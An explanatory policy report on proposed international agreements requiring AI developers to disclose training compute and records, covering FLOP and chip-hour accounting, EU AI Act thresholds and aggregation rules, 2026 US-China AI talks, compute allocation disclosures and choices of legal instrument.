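# International agreements requiring private AI developers to disclose compute or training records

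## What such an agreement would ask of companies, and where matters stand

An international agreement on compute disclosure would require private AI companies to tell an authority outside their own country how much computing they use or how they trained a model. No such agreement appears to be in force. However, researchers have drafted treaties that include this requirement, and private firms' data already crosses borders under older agreements on chemicals, nuclear material, tax and banking, so we can describe fairly closely how one would work.

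A hypothetical company in California has just trained a large model, using 50,000 specialised chips for 100 days, some of them in a rented data centre in Norway. Under such an agreement, it would have to report how many chips it used, for how long and where, and the total amount of computation. It might also have to keep its logs in case of an inspection. The report would go to a US government office, and from there to a body in which other governments, possibly including China's, have a seat.

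### Compute and training records

Training an AI model means using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. "Compute" means the computing used to develop or run an AI system, whether measured in FLOP or chip-hours.

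A chip-hour is one AI chip assigned to a task for one hour. The California run is easy to count that way: 50,000 chips × 24 hours × 100 days gives 120 million chip-hours. Getting from there to FLOP takes an assumption. A high-end chip of 2023 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they reach 35% of the maximum, the run comes to

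120,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 50% utilization, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 40% higher for the same number of chips running for the same 100 days. A company required to report only FLOP therefore has some room in choosing its figure. Chip-hours are easier to check, but they are a less certain measure of how much training took place.

A training record contains much more than either number. It shows which chips the company used and when, and it includes the code, identifiers for the data, and copies of the model saved during the run. An inspector would need much of this information to check the declared total, but it could also help competitors.

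Governments look at compute because they can count little else in AI development. A better training method can be sent in an email, but 50,000 chips leave a record of invoices and need a building that draws about 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of servers and cooling. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs $240 million, excluding salaries. Few firms can afford that. When the White House gathered the leading American developers to sign a safety pledge in September 2026, there were only six companies, including the chip-maker Nvidia.

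Compute is a mediocre measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of it, so two training runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability. But a run's compute can be a reason to examine it early, since training takes months before there is a finished model to test. An agreement would probably set a reporting threshold and require reports only from developers who use more compute than that.

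### The path of a report

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, completes a declaration, which is a formal report, made under a legal duty, of facts that someone can check later. The developer sends it to the national authority, the office in its home state that collects declarations. The national authority passes it on to the receiving body, which is either a foreign authority or an international organisation.

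Companies would report through a national authority because states, not companies, sign treaties. A California company would have to report only if the United States passed a law requiring it.

The remaining party, the intermediary, is outside this chain. It is a company that holds information about somebody else's compute, such as a cloud provider, chip seller or data-centre owner. In the example, the Norwegian data centre's owner knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and could report that to Norway's national authority. If the developer declared 120 million chip-hours but its suppliers' reports added up to 170 million, the receiving body could ask about the discrepancy without first sending an inspector to California.

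In the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, the national authority would be the weakest part of such an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the two governments' readiness for AI talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both, in which the officials who can test advanced models have little power over them and the officials with power cannot test them. The main American center of expertise is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it can neither license a model nor stop its release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of the most cyber-capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. This is also voluntary, and which models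 it covers depends on a classified benchmark of cyber skills rather than a quantity of compute. In China, half a dozen ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the riskiest models.

A new office could plausibly learn to handle compute reports sooner than it could learn to test models, because receiving a form and adding up chip-hours takes much less skill than judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The office would still need a law that gives it authority.

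The closest thing now in force is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers, wherever they are based, to notify the European Commission of any model they offer in the EU that was trained with more than a set amount of compute. The rule covers American firms, but the EU imposed it as a condition of entering its market. The United States never agreed to it and receives no reports in return.

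### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on generalist diplomats running the talks without the institutions that understood the models or had authority over them.

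Talks resumed in 2026. After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government did not issue a similar statement at first. From 20 to 23 September, trade delegations met in New York and Washington and placed the dialogue on AI risk within their existing economic consultations, which also cover tariffs and are led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China's Commerce Ministry considers a first session already held, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

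The White House published the written result late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi's state visit. China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost clause for clause. The two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in or by November, and agree to open a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and implies nothing about how capable the systems are. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's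 wording".

Those two items are all the governments put in writing about AI in September. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notifications each side would have to give the other. Neither government's passage on AI mentions compute, training runs or company records.

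Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for cyber and biological weapons capabilities that reach non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This is the closest any of the talks have come to the developers' own work, but officials can compare testing methods without any company disclosing its records.

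Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, VOA reported, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump, who had resisted guardrails as recently as September, announced the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details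 on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

Both governments care a great deal about each other's computing, but mostly as something to withhold or replace. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A data-centre owner can hardly obey such a rule without finding out who its customers are, information that a disclosure agreement would also require. For now, if the United States is collecting this information at all, it is doing so to keep China from using the chips.

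The two presidents' next meeting was set for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In a briefing written before the autumn summits, Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years and to lead to a layered set of arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. These would include technical channels between expert bodies and narrow confidence-building measures on cyber and biological misuse. Compute reporting would fit among the confidence-building measures, though the briefing does not list it as one.

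Other forums have gone no further. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a recurring Global Dialogue, but neither has the power to require records from companies. The G7's reporting framework is voluntary, the Council of Europe's AI convention does not require compute reporting, and the treaty texts that do are researchers' drafts. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The American position is close to the opposite. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 to stay out of the subject.

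### Promises by companies

Four days after the September fact sheet, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board reads the results and makes sure problems get fixed.

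The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, and it does not bar a company from choosing and paying its own auditor or from keeping the audit report private. The paperwork goes no further than a committee of the company's own directors, so no government, domestic or foreign, receives it. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and monitoring during training would produce logs that such a law could cover.

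Part of the industry debate has shifted from auditing to the speed of AI development. An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools to pace that development. Compute reports are an obvious candidate, because it is hard to coordinate a slowdown when developers can't see how fast others are moving. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported pacing in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

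### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of compulsory reporting can argue that if the safe amount of slowing depends on the gap between the United States and China, each government needs to know roughly what the other's companies are training. At present, each has to piece this together from published benchmarks, intelligence and guesswork. Voluntary disclosure is not enough, because a company that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage and can stop when the facts become awkward. A legal duty covering every large developer removes that disadvantage. The reporting need not be onerous, since the basic figures concern a few firms and a limited number of runs, and the firms already track chip use for their own engineers and accountants. Companies can also file declarations while a run is still going, whereas an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. But declarations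 from a rival have little value unless each side can check them, and Washington and Beijing do not yet have a way to do so.

Opponents worry most about who would read the reports. The timing and size of a run reveal something about a company's plans, and the detailed records reveal its methods, so a receiving body that included Chinese officials, or just had poor computer security, could hand American research to its closest competitors. Asia Society notes that Chinese cyber theft of intellectual property and the copying of US models through their outputs already make parts of the bilateral agenda hard to discuss. Reporting also costs money for lawyers, secure storage and staff time, but this is the weakest objection when a run costs $240 million. The most political objection is that a register of large training runs is the first half of a licensing system. Trump opposes "any form of globalist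 regulation", Kratsios rejects "a globalist scheme of control", and some in Washington see even the voluntary review of models as a form of licensing. They have a point, since many people who want the reports want them so that a government can act on them. The fear of leaks is easier to address, because it depends heavily on what companies have to report. A rounded total of FLOP, filed after the run has ended, would add little to what a rival could estimate from the finished model, whereas the code and data identifiers might save the rival months of work.

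## Which records to require, and how to count computing

How much a leak could hurt a company depends on which records it must disclose. A list of its chips reveals the least, and the complete log of a training run reveals the most. The total compute of each run and the division of a company's compute among its uses fall in between. The comparison below uses a hypothetical developer that owns 100,000 AI chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and spends 90 days of the year training one large model on all of them.

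### From a list of chips to the full log

A chip inventory lists the chips a company owns or rents and where they are. The body that receives it can work out the most computing the company could have done. For example, 100,000 chips running all year come to 876 million chip-hours. A rival government would learn where the chips are, though chip sellers' invoices and a data centre's power supply already reveal much of this. Every other record depends on the inventory. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that an auditor has to confirm both that a company used its visible chips as it claimed and that it has no others. An accurate account of 100,000 chips is of little use if the company has another 50,000 it hasn't disclosed.

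The total compute of each run shows who is training something large, and when. The 90-day run takes 216 million chip-hours, about a quarter of the developer's capacity for the year. The EU already collects this kind of record. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer reports compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains how it estimated the figure. From a figure such as 3.1 × 10^26, a competitor can guess what the run cost but not how the model works.

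The filing date is more sensitive because it can reveal a company's plans to any foreign government that receives the notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the main run starts, so the notice can arrive months before the model exists. Drafters could let companies file after the run, but officials would then lose the early warning that is the reason for counting compute.

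A record of the 90-day run doesn't account for 660 million chip-hours of the developer's annual capacity. A breakdown of compute by use would show how much of that went to customers' requests, experiments and safety testing, and how much went unused. Competitors and investors would like to know how much capacity a company's customers use, but the breakdown doesn't reveal the company's methods, and it covers work that a run total leaves out. Lifland argues that if a policy only delays training runs, companies will keep improving their methods in the meantime, and progress could then jump once a run is approved. He adds that China could steal the unused methods during the delay.

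The detailed training record would let an inspector confirm that a run happened as declared, but companies guard even small pieces of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his own company's curve. Each company had released only one line on a chart, yet Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data.

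Anthropic showed much more to METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers interviewed staff, saw internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a lot of what METR published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

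McCandlish's worry about readers of a public report also applies to an inspectorate with foreign members. A workable agreement would probably have companies file the inventory, the run totals and perhaps the division of compute, and keep the detailed record themselves, where inspectors could consult it if the totals didn't add up.

### Two ways to count a run

The Commission lets a developer count from the chips or from the model. The hardware method is the same calculation as for the California run. It multiplies four numbers, the last of which is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average:

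compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization.

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so for the invented run at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate the total for each period and add the results. For a mix of chips, it uses a weighted average of their peaks. Utilization is the least certain of the four inputs. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed 50% utilization to get its answer of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

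The architecture method ignores the chips. It multiplies the number of training passes through the network by the number of operations in each pass. For a large, dense transformer, a common design for language models, this comes to about:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another four. If the invented model has 10^12 parameters and the developer trained it on 5 × 10^13 tokens, the total is:

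6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Both methods can give wrong totals. The formula with the 6 assumes that every token passes through the whole network, but many large models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of it. For a model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token, the formula would give a total ten times too high. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The abstract of *Training compute thresholds* lists complex architectures as a difficulty and calls for standard methods.

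An estimate of computing based on hardware use can be inaccurate if it assumes the wrong numerical precision. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit but calculates its total from the chip's 16-bit peak speed would therefore report about half the true figure.

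### When the two counts disagree

For the invented run, the two counts differ by less than 4%. A large gap would need an explanation. If the hardware count is much higher, the chips did work that the formula leaves out. They may have repeated part of the run after a crash, generated training data, or trained an undeclared second model. If the architecture count is higher, either the formula doesn't fit the model or some of the training ran on undeclared chips.

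Suppose the developer declares only 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The architecture method then gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^26. But the run used 216 million chip-hours, so the chips would have averaged only 12% of their peak speed. At two dollars per chip-hour, the company would have spent $432 million on work that a cluster running at 40% of peak could have done for about $125 million. This could be an honest mistake, but an inspector would want to see the logs.

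Smaller gaps prove nothing under the EU's rules, because the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Two honest estimates of the same run could therefore differ by a factor of nearly 1.9, if one were 30% too low and the other 30% too high. This tolerance makes sense for the EU's purpose, which is to find out whether a model is above a threshold, but it is poorly suited to cross-checking. For the invented run, 30% is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for nine more training runs at the EU's threshold.

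A treaty could avoid much of this problem by asking developers for chip-hours as well as FLOP, since the data-centre owner's bill should show nearly the same number of chip-hours.

### Thresholds in law and in drafts

Most existing thresholds count FLOP, though they serve different purposes. The lowest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban the largest training runs and have the authorities monitor mid-sized ones.

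The rental costs below assume the invented developer's chips, 40% utilization and two dollars per chip-hour.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Legal status | Rental cost at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must publish information about its model and report serious safety incidents | In force since January 2026 | $140 million |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Developer had to report training and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | $140 million |
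| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission presumes systemic risk; developer must notify it within two weeks | Duty applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | $14 million |
| MIRI draft, upper line | 10^24 | Ban on the training run | Researchers' proposal | $1.4 million |
| MIRI draft, lower line | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring by the authorities | Researchers' proposal | $14,000 |

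At 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the invented run exceeds all five thresholds. Smaller models better show how the thresholds differ. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Their MIRI draft treaty would have banned both runs, but neither reaches the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines give compute estimates of between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for eight models, most of them language models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Each would have needed approval under the MIRI draft.

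Scher and colleagues deliberately set low thresholds, arguing that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. That reasoning fits a ban better than a duty to report. With a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a university group that rented $14,000 worth of computing would have to file a declaration, and a new national authority would spend its first years reviewing declarations from harmless projects. For an agreement about the leading companies, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is a more plausible starting threshold.

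A fixed compute threshold will become outdated, because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. To keep covering models of a given ability, drafters would have to lower the threshold over time. If they wanted reports only from the few most advanced developers, they would have to raise it as everyone buys more chips. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A treaty would need a similar mechanism, since governments could not renegotiate the whole text for each change.

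### What a threshold on single runs misses

If an agreement counted each run separately, the invented developer could stop every two days, save the model and call the next stretch a new run. Each of the 45 pieces would use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. An aggregation rule prevents this by adding up the compute from related work before comparing the total with the threshold. The Commission's version treats everything a developer does to a model, from the start of the main pretraining run onward, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that starts from existing weights (the parameters of a model it already has) must add the compute that went into those weights.

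Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data, counts toward the same total. A separate threshold applies when a different company modifies the model.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning needs more care. After pretraining, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it toward whatever worked. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and he notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. The architecture formula also leaves out this compute if the developer counts only pretraining tokens. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so a drafter should name that work explicitly. The Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it exempts training the auxiliary "reward models" that can score the attempts.

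Synthetic data is training material that another model writes. If the data stays private, the developer has to count all the computing used to generate it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computing for all 100. The developer doesn't have to count the computing behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because that data may look the same as other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but its rivals could then use the data too.

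The exemption for distillation is more worrying. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger parent model, and the Commission doesn't require the developer to count the parent's training compute. The invented model could be the parent of a small model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would stay under the EU's threshold even though it had gained much of its parent's ability. If the parent never left the company, the Commission might not learn of it, since these duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. A treaty should require developers to name the parent of any distilled model, which would add one line to a form.

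A model's capabilities can also improve after all training has ended, partly because a developer can spend heavily on running the finished model, known as inference. Rules for adding up training compute don't count the computing used for this. The conference paper *Beyond Compute* describes models that make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem rather than one, and warns that thresholds may create a false sense of security about models well below them. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, adds that a model's abilities depend heavily on the tools available to it, such as coding environments and web search. It concludes that training compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, but that compute rules keep advantages many other approaches lack.

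A broader rule could count all the computing one developer does in a year, including exploratory experiments, which the Commission exempts when they yield only lessons for the researchers. But adding up the EU's totals for each model would count shared training more than once. If two models start from the same weights, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and each adds 10^25, their cumulative totals sum to 6.2 × 10^26, while the company used only 3.2 × 10^26. Chip-hours avoid the double counting, since a chip that is busy with one job can't run another at the same time.

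### Accounting for all of a company's compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a format, based on chip-hours, for verified compute allocation disclosures. These are regular, externally audited reports of how a company divides its compute among uses. Lifland made the case for them, and a week later *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the details. Companies would keep a database of all the compute they use. Each entry would give the chip type, the time window and the chip-hours, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

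| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; other jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the text feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | The internal access key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the text feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
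| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model; tokens; transcript; the work it watches |

In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of the log, one entry records that a named employee used 96,000 chip-hours to run a training script on a mixture of web data. An auditor could follow the links between entries, for example from an AI agent to the experiments it launched, which matters when agents do a good part of a company's research. The log leaves out transcripts that a customer's contract forbids the company to keep.

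The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to help sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Capabilities work includes training stronger models, generating or filtering data, running experiments to improve algorithms, and the internal inference that supports these. Spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks go into a separate idle category.

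Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, and 2% on serving customer traffic that it later uses in training. Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse, take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The traffic used in training also improves the models, so the capabilities share is really 66%. If the invented developer followed the same pattern, its capabilities work would use 578 million chip-hours a year. The 90-day run would be little more than a third of that, and a rule that covered only large runs would miss the rest.

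Only the company and its auditor would see the entries. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with the shares, the conversion ratios between chips, and an account of how the company and its auditor made the estimate. The summary would also list unresolved discrepancies, give a likely error rate, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

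Suppose a company has mislabelled projects that make up 10% of its supposedly harmless compute. If projects are sampled in proportion to their compute, the chance that at least one of these turns up in 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Splitting the work into many small projects doesn't help the company, because the odds depend on the total share. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and a mislabelled project that is drawn will be caught only if its description looks suspicious.

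Dean and Larsen would first have companies include the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it into financial filings or a regulation with penalties strong enough to deter misreporting. They expect that a chief executive liable for the numbers would want to check them internally, which seems right. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

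Their proposal is for companies and isn't backed by a treaty, but most of it would work in one. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, so a national authority could receive the summaries in confidence. Governments probably don't need reports every two weeks, and quarterly reports would reveal less about when a company starts something new.

### What counts as capabilities research

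The shares mean little unless companies sort their work in the same way, and there is no agreed line between research that makes AI more capable and research that doesn't. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They concede that this category is hard to define crisply, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large gains with compute it has labelled as something else.

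*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes tests for such a definition. Under a good definition, restricting capabilities compute would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies reframed their work to escape the label, and reasonable experts would largely agree on how to classify a given activity. The paper points out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all these tests.

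They reject it because it would leave companies no unrestricted compute to spend on safety and would discourage companies from serving the public. They want companies to serve the public because that spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their own definition is narrower but leans toward counting too much, and it treats activities that use very little compute as negligible. If even that proves hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

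Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so the work counts as capabilities research under Larsen and Dean's test. This classification matters little if companies only have to disclose their computing, but it would matter a good deal under a limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. Under such a cap, a team doing this work would compete for chips with the people building the next model, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute how work is classified.

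Definitions are less of a problem for an agreement that only requires disclosure than for one that also limits what companies may do. They would still cause trouble between governments, because American and Chinese officials would each apply the definition to their own companies, and a share counted as 40% in one country might be counted as 60% in the other. It would be safer to ask for categories that are easier to recognise, such as serving customers, idle machines and everything else. "Everything else" would be close to Westover and Sheffield's very simple definition, and the body receiving the records could still see it grow or shrink.

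Some researchers doubt that shares of compute are the right thing to limit. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which examines a related rule that would let a company use only models of at least a certain age for its AI research. They judge compute caps about as good as this rule or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

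An agreement that sets a cap should require records of how developers divide their compute, while one that sets a rule about the age of models should require records of which model did the work in every internal job. Dean and Larsen's log records the model used for internal inference, but its research entries have no field for the model.

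## Choosing the legal instrument and the authority to conclude it

Once negotiators have settled which records they want, they have to decide how to obtain them. Many states could join a treaty, or two could make a bilateral agreement. The UN Security Council could order every government to require disclosure. Companies could also report voluntarily, as some AI developers already do under a G7 scheme.

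### Four kinds of promise

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How long one example took | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaty | States that ratify it | Chemical Weapons Convention: over four years from first signatures to entry into force | Usually a few months' notice |
| Bilateral agreement | The two states | New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons: under two years from first talks to entry into force | Usually a few months' notice |
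| Security Council resolution | All 193 UN members | Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction: about seven months from proposal to adoption | No exit; the Council has to end the duty |
| Voluntary reporting | Nobody | G7 Hiroshima framework: 16 months from code of conduct to reporting form | Stop filing |

A treaty with many parties is slow because each state has to ratify it, which means confirming its signature and accepting the legal duty. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty opened for signature when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 still wouldn't be in force. Governments might accept the delay in order to cover more countries, since a reporting duty that applied in only two would give a developer some reason to train its models in a third.

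An agreement between the United States and China would need only two ratifications and would cover most of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if those two countries halted AI development without making others stop, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. That is a serious problem for a ban but matters less for a reporting agreement, because knowing what American and Chinese companies are training is useful even if nobody knows what French ones are doing.

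Once the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can give orders that every UN member must carry out, including states that never agreed to them. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Resolution 2396, adopted in 2017 to stop terrorists from travelling, is closer to compute reporting because it requires states to collect data from private companies, in this case passenger data from airlines operating in their territory. But it only encourages governments to share that data with each other. A resolution on compute would have to make sharing compulsory, or the United States could keep the records it collected from American developers to itself.

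The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a resolution can't replace an understanding between them, but it could extend that understanding to all other states. Governments that had no part in the deal would probably object, as several did in 2004, that the Council was legislating for the world. Unless the resolution has an end date, any permanent member can also veto its repeal, which makes this the hardest of the four instruments to escape.

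Governments can set up voluntary reporting without legislative approval. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The questions are mostly about process, and a company can complete the form without giving a figure for compute. The scheme shows that an international organisation can receive reports from AI companies without going through a national authority, as long as the companies are willing.

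### How the Council of Europe's convention has fared

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has already produced one binding treaty on AI, which it negotiated between June 2022 and March 2024 and opened for signature that September. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

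The convention enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state of the Council, and it has decided to join without its own 27 member states, all of which are. That leaves 19 members whose ratification could count toward the three, and 15 of them have signed. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

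Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, gives two reasons for the delay in ratification. Ratifying is harder than signing because it can require a vote in parliament, negotiations between ministries and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member governments that would start interpreting the text once it was in force. Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose work the article discusses, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Under the general law of treaties, signatories that have not yet ratified still have one duty, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty would do very little for a disclosure agreement, because a state that had only signed would not have to report anything.

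Even once in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would let each government decide how to deal with private companies. Article 3 requires a party to apply the convention to its public authorities (Council of Europe, 2024). For private actors, the party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can amend the declaration at any time. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

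Three signatories have made the declaration. Norway will apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the principles to companies that offer or use AI systems in its territory.

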